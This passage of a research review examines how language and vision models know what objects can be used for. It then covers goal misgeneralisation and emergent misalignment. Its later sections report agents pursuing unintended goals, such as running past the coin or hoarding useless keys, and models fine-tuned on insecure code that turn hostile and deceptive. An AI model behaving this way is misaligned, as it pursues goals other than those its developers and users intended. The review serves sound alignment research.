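The team started each problem by picking a use from the database, then had GPT-5.2 describe a situation that called for it without revealing the answer. A language model compared the intended part with the other parts of the same object and with other objects in the scene. If another part of the same object was better, the team discarded the problem. If another object was better, they left that object out. The model being tested received the situation and a description of every part of every remaining object.

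The last column of the table is the second score divided by the first, which is how often a model that got the right object also got the right part.

| | Right object | Right object and part | Right part, given the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 41% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% | 37% |
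| People | 45.0% | 14.6% | 32% |

The team interprets the drop from 51.5% to 19.1% as a failure to ground a plausible choice in physical detail. Picking a part at random from the right object would be correct about 15% of the time, so 37% indicates some knowledge of parts, but not much.

However, ten volunteers with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the problems and scored below the model average on both measures. The team attributes this to the difficulty of keeping track of many objects and parts from written descriptions, without seeing or handling anything. That explanation is plausible, but it means the models' low scores can't show that they lack an ability people have.

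The official answers may also be debatable. When the volunteers saw the official answer and the reasons for it, they rated its persuasiveness 3.58 out of 5 on average. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, preferred the official answer to the tested models' wrong ones in over 95% of cases, but it had also seen the official justification. GPT-5.2, which wrote the descriptions and the problems, chose the official answer only 18.2% of the time. This doesn't prove that the answers are arbitrary, because describing one part at a time is easier than comparing dozens. Still, a low score could mean that a model made different but reasonable choices.

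The team defends accepting only one answer because it makes measurement clear, and doesn't claim that real problems have only one solution. They also say that GPT-5.2 only filled in a fixed structure and so didn't determine what counts as creative. But GPT-5.2 supplied the uses for each part, and a language model selected the best use, so any mistakes or biases those models have about objects could become part of the answer key.

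Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card, beat GPT-5.2 by almost 8 points. The team concludes that skill in reasoning and skill in discovering new uses are separate. But when both models found the right object and part, GPT-5.2 explained how to use it much better, averaging 3.87 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.65 for Qwen3-32B. That Qwen3-32B was better at finding uses but worse at explaining how they work suggests it was relying on looser associations.

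Qwen3-32B's lead also depended on the format. On a tenth of the problems, the team had models request the objects' descriptions one at a time. Qwen3-32B's score for choosing both the right object and the right part fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. Most models answered after looking at only a few objects. When they got both the object and the part wrong, they had often never looked at the right object. As in Twenty Questions, low scores partly reflect how models gather information.

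The best evidence for recall in *CreativityBench* is that models did better on common uses. If they inferred every use from the listed attributes, it shouldn't matter much how common the use was. The models' scores rose with the number of similar uses in the database, and were higher for substitutions that GPT-5.2 had rated natural than for those it had rated far-fetched. People's scores varied less, although 100 problems are too few to be sure.

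That pattern did not carry over to pictures in the later test by Qian and colleagues. More natural uses were no easier than unusual ones, and models explored for longer before answering. The researchers suggest that more objects in a scene can serve a common use, which makes it harder to pick the best one. If so, a model that recalls the right kind of object would still have to compare the candidates' physical details, which it can't do by recall alone.

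## Whether images, video or a body change what models know about use

A model trained only on text cannot look at a shirt or pick it up to check whether it is dry enough to be useful. Pictures, video or a robot's body could plausibly supply what text leaves out. A photograph shows that a shirt is wide and limp, which writers seldom mention. Video can also show what happens when somebody uses it, such as the cloth darkening as it absorbs water. Controlling a body adds the results of the learner's own actions, including the failures. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) repeats a comparison of the step from text to images with going from "reading" to "watching TV", and calls this step a rather superficial form of embodiment.

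A model can also get pictures during training or as part of a question. Pictures in training might change what it knows about shirts in general, while a picture in a question gives it information about one particular shirt. Many studies change both at once, so a better score doesn't show which of the two helped.

### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists have collected ratings of how much people experience thousands of concepts through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words using the same instructions. The study also included ratings of seven more general features, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine. The table shows how closely each model's ranking of the words matched people's, where 1 is a perfect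 match and 0 is no relationship.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor features (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |

The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The models again agreed with people most strongly on the general features and less on the senses and action. The researchers also checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as another person would. GPT-4 did so on all seven general features, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. GPT-3.5 did so on four general features and none of the senses or body parts.

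The action ratings measure how much people experience a thing through a part of the body, such as "towel" through the hands, rather than what the thing can do. A model could get that rating wrong and still know that towels and shirts can be used to dry feet, so the weakness on action doesn't show that models lack knowledge of affordances.

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 may come from its training on images, which GPT-3.5 lacked, but the two models may also differ in size, training text and how OpenAI tuned them afterwards. Any of these could improve a rating. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of images when the companies publish so little about training. But they found that the gains were largest for features that go together with sight in people's ratings, as would be expected if images were responsible. A feature's association with sight accounted for 70% of the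 variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

This is reasonable evidence that images helped, but the visual features also had the most room to improve. GPT-3.5 started near the bottom on sight and ease of imagining, and above 0.90 on pleasantness. A better model trained only on text might have made some of the same gains.

Later work gives a reason to be wary of the ratings themselves. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o mini, a model that accepts images. Its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, so whatever it had learned from pictures didn't show in its answers. Further training on human ratings raised the match between the model's overall pattern of ratings and people's from 0.19 to 0.72 on English words. Training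 on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.58. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, the match on action also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The model had gained only examples of how people answer, not a new sense. Perhaps it already had much of the information and needed to learn what kind of answer was wanted. Another result partly supports this. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory questions in a question-and-answer format, its ratings of individual words came no closer to people's on average. What it learned depended heavily on the form of the task, so a poor score on a rating task is weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying knowledge.

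*The Grounding Gap* (2026) supports the same conclusion for abstract concepts. The properties that 21 models listed for these concepts differed greatly from the ones people list, but two of Google's Gemma 3 models contained features related to the senses, internal states and social life.

### The same model before and after images

A fairer test compares a language model with a copy that has had further training on pictures. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for knowledge of categories, such as the fact that a robin is a bird, using questions asked only in words. The copies trained on pictures often did better, but further tests found no significant difference in the two versions' knowledge of categories. The two versions did differ in how they represented questions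 that required this knowledge, and the researchers conclude that visual training made the models better at using knowledge they already had.

If affordances work the same way, a model trained on pictures might choose Erik's shirt more often without having learned anything new about cloth. But text is full of statements about categories, so pictures had little to add on that subject. They could add more about stiffness or thickness, which writers mention less often. There doesn't seem to be an equally well controlled comparison for the uses of objects. Adak and colleagues came fairly close when they compared FLAN-T5-XXL with a vision-language model built on it, but they also gave the second model pictures with each question.

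Even when a model has learned something useful from pictures, it may not apply it to text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) also compares models before and after visual training, mainly from the Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral families. The study only used models that did better on a task given as an image than as text, which establishes that they had the visual features the task needed. The models used these features poorly when the task came in words, although training in which a model learns from its own outputs can help. A model like this could see thousands of pictures of cloths on wet floors and still get little benefit from them when it reads about Erik. On Glenberg and Robertson's theory, human readers do connect words to what they have perceived, by replacing the word "shirt" with a mental stand-in for the thing.

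Cameron Jones, Bergen and Trott looked for signs of that step in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (2024), using a method from psychology. After reading that somebody hammered a nail into a wall, people recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster than a vertical one, although the sentence doesn't mention the nail's direction. The researchers tested whether vision-language models also match a sentence more strongly with the picture that fits what it implies. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape but not to implied size or orientation, and their responses couldn't fully account for people's. Size and orientation matter a great deal for use, since a doll's towel is too small to dry an adult and an upside-down cup can't hold water.

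### Pictures of the object in question

Showing a model an object instead of describing it has had mixed results, although it ought to be more reliable because the model doesn't have to infer what the object looks like. In the study by Gjerde and colleagues, for instance, GPT-4o found substitute tools about as well from pictures as from words, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse from pictures.

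Vision models sometimes miss distinctions that are clear in text. A robot has to push a door handle down but twist a doorknob. Burghouts, Schaaphok and colleagues (2024), in *Affordance Perception by a Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Model with Efficient Error Correction*, found that ChatGPT described both correctly in text. But GLIP, a model that locates named objects in images, often labelled handles as knobs, which would lead a robot to try the wrong movement. The test used only 11 labelled images from one building, and GLIP is an old model.

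To correct the errors, a person labelled seven doors and openers in three frames of video, and a simple program gave each new object the label of the example it most resembled. Scores rose sharply, which suggests that the images had contained enough information to tell a handle from a knob, but GLIP lacked a good link between that information and the right word.

*Probing and Bridging Geometry–Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* describes something similar on a larger scale. DINO, a model trained on images, encodes the structure of objects' parts. Flux, which generates images from descriptions, has internal maps that link a verb to the region of an object where the action would take place. So models can learn from images about the parts and places that matter for use, but selecting the part that suits a task is a further step.

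Qian and colleagues tried to teach this directly by training two small Qwen models to find unusual uses in pictured scenes. The models first imitated good searches. They then learned to prefer the better of two possible next steps from the same point in a search. The worse step was often fluent and plausible but attributed a property to an object that lacked it. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model named both the right object and the right part.

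| | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| Imitation only | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| Preferences only | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| Both | 41.7 | 39.3 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the right part of an object more often. When the smaller model had the right object, it chose the right part 40% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. In one problem, soft hair and soap block a sink's narrow overflow slot. The untrained model chose a razor blade. The trained model also considered the blade, but then inspected a beard trimmer and chose its plastic comb, whose teeth fit the slot and won't damage anything.

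The two models kept most of their gains when the required answer format changed, scoring 38.4% and 34.5%. Since the test objects and scenes were also new to them, this is good evidence that they didn't memorise particular answers. It is weaker evidence of a general skill, because the same procedure generated the training and test problems from the same database of affordances. A model may have learned which kinds of answer tend to be labelled best in that database. Testing the trained models on problems that somebody else wrote, such as the one with the swimming cap, would help to settle this.

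Both Qwen models had learned from a huge number of images but still did poorly. Including pictures in the question helped, since models generally scored lowest without them. But the large improvement came from lessons about which properties to look for and which tempting answers to reject, and much of that information could be put into words.

### Where things are and what they are for

Video might teach models more about what objects are for, because it can show them in use. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,555 multiple-choice questions about 134 videos of indoor spaces. Three tasks are about where things are: counting objects that meet some condition, following a path and working out a room's layout. The other three are about what things are for: matching objects that work together (such as a remote control and a television),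 planning how to operate a device and finding out why one isn't working. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows the average score for each group of three tasks.

| | Where things are | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 74.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 67.8 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 61.9 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 61.5 | 40.2 |
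| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.7 | 48.2 |

Every model in the table did better on the first group, although the gap was only about 4 or 5 points for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.1% on the spatial task of counting, which was lower than its score on any of the tasks about use.

Comparing the two LLaVA families gives a rough, uncontrolled test of what video adds in training, since the families may differ in other ways. LLaVA-Video's training concentrated on video, while LLaVA-OneVision's mixed still images and video. At both sizes, LLaVA-Video scored 6 to 9 points higher on where things are and 4 to 8 points lower on what they are for. The losses were mainly on operating and repairing devices, which require knowing what is in the manual. At matching objects, the smaller LLaVA-Video did better than its LLaVA-OneVision counterpart and the larger one did worse. Still, the pattern doesn't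 support the idea that training on more video automatically teaches a model about use.

Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they test links between objects and functions, not how affordances depend on the agent. Knowing which remote control goes with which television is knowledge of design and custom. The questions about devices partly test whether a model can find and follow instructions, and GPT-5's score on them differed by up to 8 points depending on whether it could search the web. A model could do well on all these questions and still fail to come up with an unusual use for an object, such as drying someone's feet with a shirt.

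The videos are also scans, filmed by moving a camera through a room. They show objects from many angles but weren't intended to show people using them. The models were surprisingly insensitive to whether the footage was continuous, which suggests that they may treat a video much like a set of separate photographs. Models could learn more from film of people spilling, wiping, bending and breaking things, which roboticists have begun to use.

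### Bodies unlike a person's

Gibson held that an affordance depends on the agent's body as well as the object. Most tests of models assume a human body, so a model can succeed by recalling what people do. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) instead describes six non-humanoid robots. Each is a cylinder 30 cm wide and 50 cm tall that moves across the floor and has one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking things up or collecting them. The scooping robot, for example, can scoop up only objects on the ground that weigh less than 1 kg and are no wider than 30 cm.

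GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 received a robot's description and real or generated images, then listed the objects the robot could act on. The researchers compared these lists with human labels for 100 kinds of object and gave each model an F1 score, which falls when a model reports a wrong affordance or misses a correct one. For a humanoid robot "with the same capabilities as a human", Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. Gemini did best on the six other robots, averaging 0.50.

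The models could therefore handle unfamiliar bodies, but the humanoid scores are a poor baseline. The researchers gave credit for only three actions: picking, pushing and lifting. When the models were told that the robot had human abilities, they often listed other things people do, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy. These answers are correct, and leaving out "push" doesn't mean a model has ruled out that a person can push a ball. The descriptions of the other robots named the ability, so the models were less likely to list unrelated actions. Their most common mistake with those robots was to omit something the robot could do.

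The lifting robot is the best test of Gibson's point. It can lift an object only if it can get underneath. A humanoid could lift 93 of the 100 kinds of object, but this robot could lift just one, because the rest were never above it. GPT-5 and Claude often reported that it could lift things lying on the ground. Avoiding this mistake requires recognising that a cylinder half a metre tall can't fit under a book on the floor. Gemini mostly avoided it, although it sometimes did so by missing the object that the robot could lift.

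The F1 score makes this failure look especially bad because the labels contain only 11 instances of something the robot could lift. A model that found all 11 but wrongly added 50 others would score only about 0.31, even if it correctly left out hundreds more.

The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, yet models answered that it could cut a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. The researchers suggest that the models don't understand materials well. That may be right, but golf balls usually have a plastic cover, many screwdrivers have plastic handles and some paint pots are plastic, so some of these answers are defensible if the description is taken literally.

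A more revealing test would ask about one object and one action at a time and change only the body. A model that understood how the action depends on the body would say that a person can lift the book from the floor but the cylinder can't, and that the cylinder can lift it from a high rack. Giving different answers for different agents isn't enough to show this understanding. According to *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the affordances that models report for the same scene change sharply with the persona they are told to adopt, but a change can be in the wrong direction.

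The book on the rack shows that an affordance can also depend on where an object is and how it is placed. Some linguists call these conditions the object's habitat. *Multimodal Semantic Simulations of Linguistically Underspecified Motion Events* (2016) defines the term and distinguishes "Gibsonian" affordances, such as grasping a cup, from "telic" ones, such as drinking from it. This is roughly the difference between what an object affords and its function.

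Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning*, tested 16 open models on questions, some with pictures, about what an object can do and how it must be placed to do it. To drive in a screw, for example, the tip of the screwdriver has to be in the screw's head. The models often did better on the first kind of question. Pictures could help, but all the models made significant errors. The lifting robot suggests that the stronger models of 2025 had not entirely overcome this weakness.

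### Training on robot actions

None of the models described so far learned by moving anything. Vision-language-action models come closer. They learn to turn images and an instruction into a robot's movements by training on recordings of robots at work. If bodily experience supplies what text and pictures lack, this training should improve a model's knowledge of what objects can do.

Most of the recent evidence concerns the opposite question, whether knowing about affordances makes a robot act better. *AffordanceWAM* (2026), one of the better-controlled experiments, trained robot models with and without extra targets that mark where to interact with a scene, and repeated the training three times from different random starts. The targets raised the success rate on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, from 57.3% to 63.7%. Adding recordings of people, which contain no robot commands,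 improved or worsened the robot's performance depending on whether the training included the affordance targets.

*AffordanceVLA* (2026) trained a model on 8.8 million questions about affordances and found that more of this training improved robot control. *VLAff* (2026) extracts places to grasp and paths of movement from first-person videos of people, then uses them to guide robots. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) converts similar videos into questions and answers about the physical world, arguing that recordings of robots alone cover too little of it.

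These projects are good evidence that teaching robots about affordances is useful. They also suggest that robot experience is currently too narrow to be the main source of this knowledge, since the builders get it from human video and written questions. For example, opening the same few drawers thousands of times teaches a robot little about cloth.

Training on actions can make a model worse at other things. *Actions as Language* (2025) addresses how to turn vision-language models into robot controllers without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. A model that lost much of what it had learned from text could control a robot arm more precisely but have less knowledge of what to do with it.

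No controlled study appears to have shown that robot training improves a model's general knowledge of use. A study could test this by training two copies of a vision-language model on the same recordings of a robot handling many kinds of object. One copy would learn to predict the robot's movements and the forces on its gripper, and the other would learn to answer written questions about the footage. Both would then take a test of unusual uses that involved no robot. The test could include the cucumber that GPT-4o wouldn't cut with a ruler, because the force readings would show how soft things give way. If only the first copy learned to choose the ruler, that would be evidence that learning to act improves knowledge of use, which comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 can't provide.

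## What this implies for models generalising goals and concepts as intended

A robot that knew a ruler could cut a cucumber would still have to work out whether its owner wanted it to use one that way. People rarely say this explicitly. They give short instructions or a few examples, which usually fit several concepts or goals, and we can tell which one a model has learned only when those concepts or goals call for different actions.

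### Propping a door open

Suppose someone who is about to carry a sofa out tells a household robot, "Use something to prop the door open," but doesn't mention the sofa. The hall contains a door key, a full toolbox and a piece of cardboard. The word "key" often appears near "door", but the key is too small to hold the door open. The toolbox would hold it most firmly, but would stick out into the doorway. The cardboard, folded and pushed under the door, would hold it well enough and leave room for the sofa.

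Now suppose that every training example had included a rubber doorstop, and that using it was always right.

| | Goes with "door" in text | Holds the door firmly | Leaves room for the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber doorstop | yes | yes | yes |
| Key | yes | no | yes |
| Toolbox | no | yes | no |
| Cardboard | no | fairly | yes |

A robot that followed word association, one that looked for the firmest hold and one that considered the speaker's purpose would all have chosen the doorstop, so even a thousand such examples would not tell them apart. The design stance doesn't help either, since nobody made the toolbox or the cardboard to hold doors. Most tests of substitute tools would detect the robot that chose the key, but they usually state the whole task, so they can't show whether a model would take account of a sofa that nobody had mentioned.

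*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the pointing fits all three. The paper also gives a practical case, an image classifier that had learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures.

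*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this ambiguity for goals. Let U be the intended goal, U′ another goal and S the set of situations in training. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if

Opt(U, σ) = Opt(U′, σ) for every σ in S

where Opt(U, σ) is the set of behaviours that achieve U best in situation σ. A system trained under these conditions may pursue U′ when the situation changes. Whether it does so depends on what the training process happens to favour, including, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization*, chance effects such as the network's random starting values.

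### The coin and the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The player starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

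Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its reward had been correct throughout training, so the failure differs from goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a developer or user setting a goal that is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

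Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that an agent trained in this way reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because the coin often lies on the route to the end. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, reached it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

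To test whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the same system had therefore generalised differently from the same training, and neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

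Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If Armstrong and colleagues' simple program is a fair guide, an agent that always ran to the end would miss about 44.5% of the moved coins, which is only about 0.9% of all the coins in training (0.02 × 0.445). Other tasks may need much more variety. Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent that had to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese in a progressively larger area around one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

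*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest expected regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare types of level have little effect. Under minimax training, missing 44.5% of moved coins would matter however rare those levels are. The paper proves that this prevents goal misgeneralisation under its assumptions. But someone still has to think of situations where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour, and include them in training.

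Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person to choose between two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", which their company's proprietary algorithm had produced from unlabelled pictures from the new levels. The person chose by picking one of two images. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. A household robot could similarly ask, "The toolbox or the cardboard?", although it would first have to recognise that the choice might matter.

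Language models can misgeneralise goals too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6", each with two unknowns whose values the model had to request first. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it responded, "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to request at least one value before answering.

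### Why a name is not a goal

In CoinRun the coin is normally at the end of the level, much as shape and function go together in most of a young child's nouns. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues separated shape from function for infants by showing them an object that was shaped like a "kiv" but couldn't cut. The levels with moved coins similarly separated the coin from the end of the level for the agent.

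Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment that looks even more like a naming test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour, whereas a young child extending a new name would probably have generalised by shape. They don't compare their agents with children, and the parallel is an inference from the experiments' similar design.

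The parallel is also imperfect because a child can use a word wrongly without wanting the wrong thing. The younger children in Gentner's experiment named the hybrid object by its shape but still took its jelly beans. A child can also know what a spoon is and still use it to hit someone.

Other speakers of the language decide whether something counts as a spoon, but whether the maze agent made a mistake depends only on what its designer intended. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing the gem is goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

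A wrong goal can also do more damage than a wrong name. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected one penalty after another. It would have received no penalties if it had done nothing, and a less capable agent would have done better.

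### Whether shared concepts come before shared values

Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems need to share people's concepts before anyone can align their values. In their example, a young child and an adult divide juice between a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one. The child thinks the taller glass holds more, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into each. She and the adult might both want equal shares and still disagree about whether the shares are equal.

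They describe language as "vital, but not sufficient" for sharing concepts, and recommend connecting a model's words to vision, touch and other senses, then refining its concepts through conversation. On this view, learning what things look like and do would be part of learning what people mean. But their argument is mostly philosophical. The evidence that images or a body improve a model's knowledge of how objects are used is still limited, and models trained only on text have done better than a strict reading of the argument would suggest.

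*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, formalises part of the argument. It uses the term "construal" for a person's simplified picture of a situation, including the relevant concepts and "related causal affordances", so the researchers themselves link affordances to values. In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

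The usual method for inferring what someone values, inverse reinforcement learning, makes this assumption. Rane and colleagues instead infer the values R and the construal T̃ together from the person's path ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer the restaurant or the bakery and equally likely to know about the building or not, which gives four combinations with a probability of 1/4 each. Suppose also that she always goes to her favourite place if she thinks she can reach it. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows about the building. She prefers the restaurant in two of the other three, so the probability that she prefers it is now 2/3. The next day she is in a street with direct access to both places, and she goes to the bakery. This leaves only the combination in which she prefers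 the bakery and didn't know about the building. The observer who assumed that she knew has no consistent explanation and must treat one of the trips as a mistake.

Rane and colleagues tested this with simple mazes and 100 people. In the hardest case, a walker who didn't know about the shortcuts reached her preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method and 70% of the people inferred the right one. In the three easier cases, at least 98% of people were right. People's answers correlated with the joint method's at 0.970 and with the standard method's at 0.757, but each correlation is based on only four cases.

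This is good evidence that misjudging what people believe can lead to misjudging what they want. It doesn't show that a system which knows what people want will act accordingly. It also complicates the case for teaching models more about affordances. The observer who misread Alice was right that she could walk through the building, but didn't know how the town looked to her.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The researchers warn that relying on preferences can reduce complex, culturally situated concepts to binary choices. In the door example, if the robot learns only that its owner preferred the cardboard to the toolbox, it can't tell whether she wanted a clear doorway or just didn't want anyone to move her tools.

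### Do human-like representations generalise better?

If shared concepts help, models whose internal representations resemble people's should cope better with unfamiliar material. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested this on 491 vision models. In their theory, they ask whether one object is more similar to a second or to a third, and measure how often a model and a person disagree. If that happens with probability ε, each answer from the person gives the model this much usable information, in bits:

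C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

C is about 0.53 at 10% disagreement and falls to 0 at 50%, where the answers are no better than coin flips. At 90% it is 0.53 again, because a model that nearly always disagrees could learn to reverse the answers. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped relationship, in which models with middling levels of agreement learn worst from few examples.

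The vision models showed such a pattern. On one measure of agreement, the five most human-like models correctly classified 59.9% of a set of deceptive natural photographs, compared with 30.9% for the five least human-like and 10.3% for five average ones. Human-like models therefore often did well, but a model could do well without being human-like. The test supports the theory only loosely, because it measured how far each model was from the average model rather than from 50% disagreement. The models also differed in design and training, either of which could have affected both human-likeness and performance. The link with learning was also much weaker for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures used to measure agreement.

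Changing a model and then testing it again gives stronger evidence. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. They then used the teacher to label a much larger set of pictures, and used those labels to adjust several existing vision models. One of these models had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after the adjustment it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

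The adjusted models learned new categories better from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on the deceptive photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So making representations more human-like can improve generalisation for images. Extending this to goals is an inference, because the models only had to identify what was in a picture, not pursue a goal.

The training also used a kind of similarity that ignores context, a limitation that Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge. Like the cosine between "thermos" and "iron", this similarity is the same for every task, so a model that matched people's sense of similarity could still choose the wrong object for a particular task.

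### What knowledge of objects leaves open

A fire extinguisher would also hold the door because it is heavy, stable and upright, and a model good at inferring uses from properties would infer this. The robot should still leave the extinguisher where people expect to find it in a fire. The reason to leave it there comes from what people care about and what might happen later, which the robot can't infer from the extinguisher's weight or shape.

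In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent used an object correctly while pursuing the wrong goal. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It could open chests with keys, but it treated the keys as worth having for their own sake.

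Better knowledge of objects may therefore change the kind of mistake a model makes, turning a robot that offers the key into one that brings the toolbox. The first robot doesn't know how to hold a door. The second fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation if it could have used the cardboard but always looks for the firmest hold. Their definition requires that a system be capable of the intended task and that its behaviour fit another goal, but not that it have an inner desire.

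It would also reveal more harmful uses. A model that knows enough about friction to see that a wedge can hold a door open can also see that it can hold the door shut with somebody on the other side. No experiment appears to have measured whether models that are better at finding unusual uses are also more likely to suggest or carry out harmful ones, so this risk is an inference too. The closest case that Shah and colleagues list is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was supposed to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It behaved as if its goal was to be informative, even when that was harmful, and more knowledge would make such a model more dangerous.

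### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Some unintended generalisation does not involve physical objects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained further on writing insecure code also behaved badly on other tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes these models as expressing hostility to humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

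*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups emergent misalignment with goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly", and the model learns something closer to the broad one. One difference is that the CoinRun agent had a correct reward, whereas here the examples themselves are bad, and they affect the model's behaviour surprisingly broadly.

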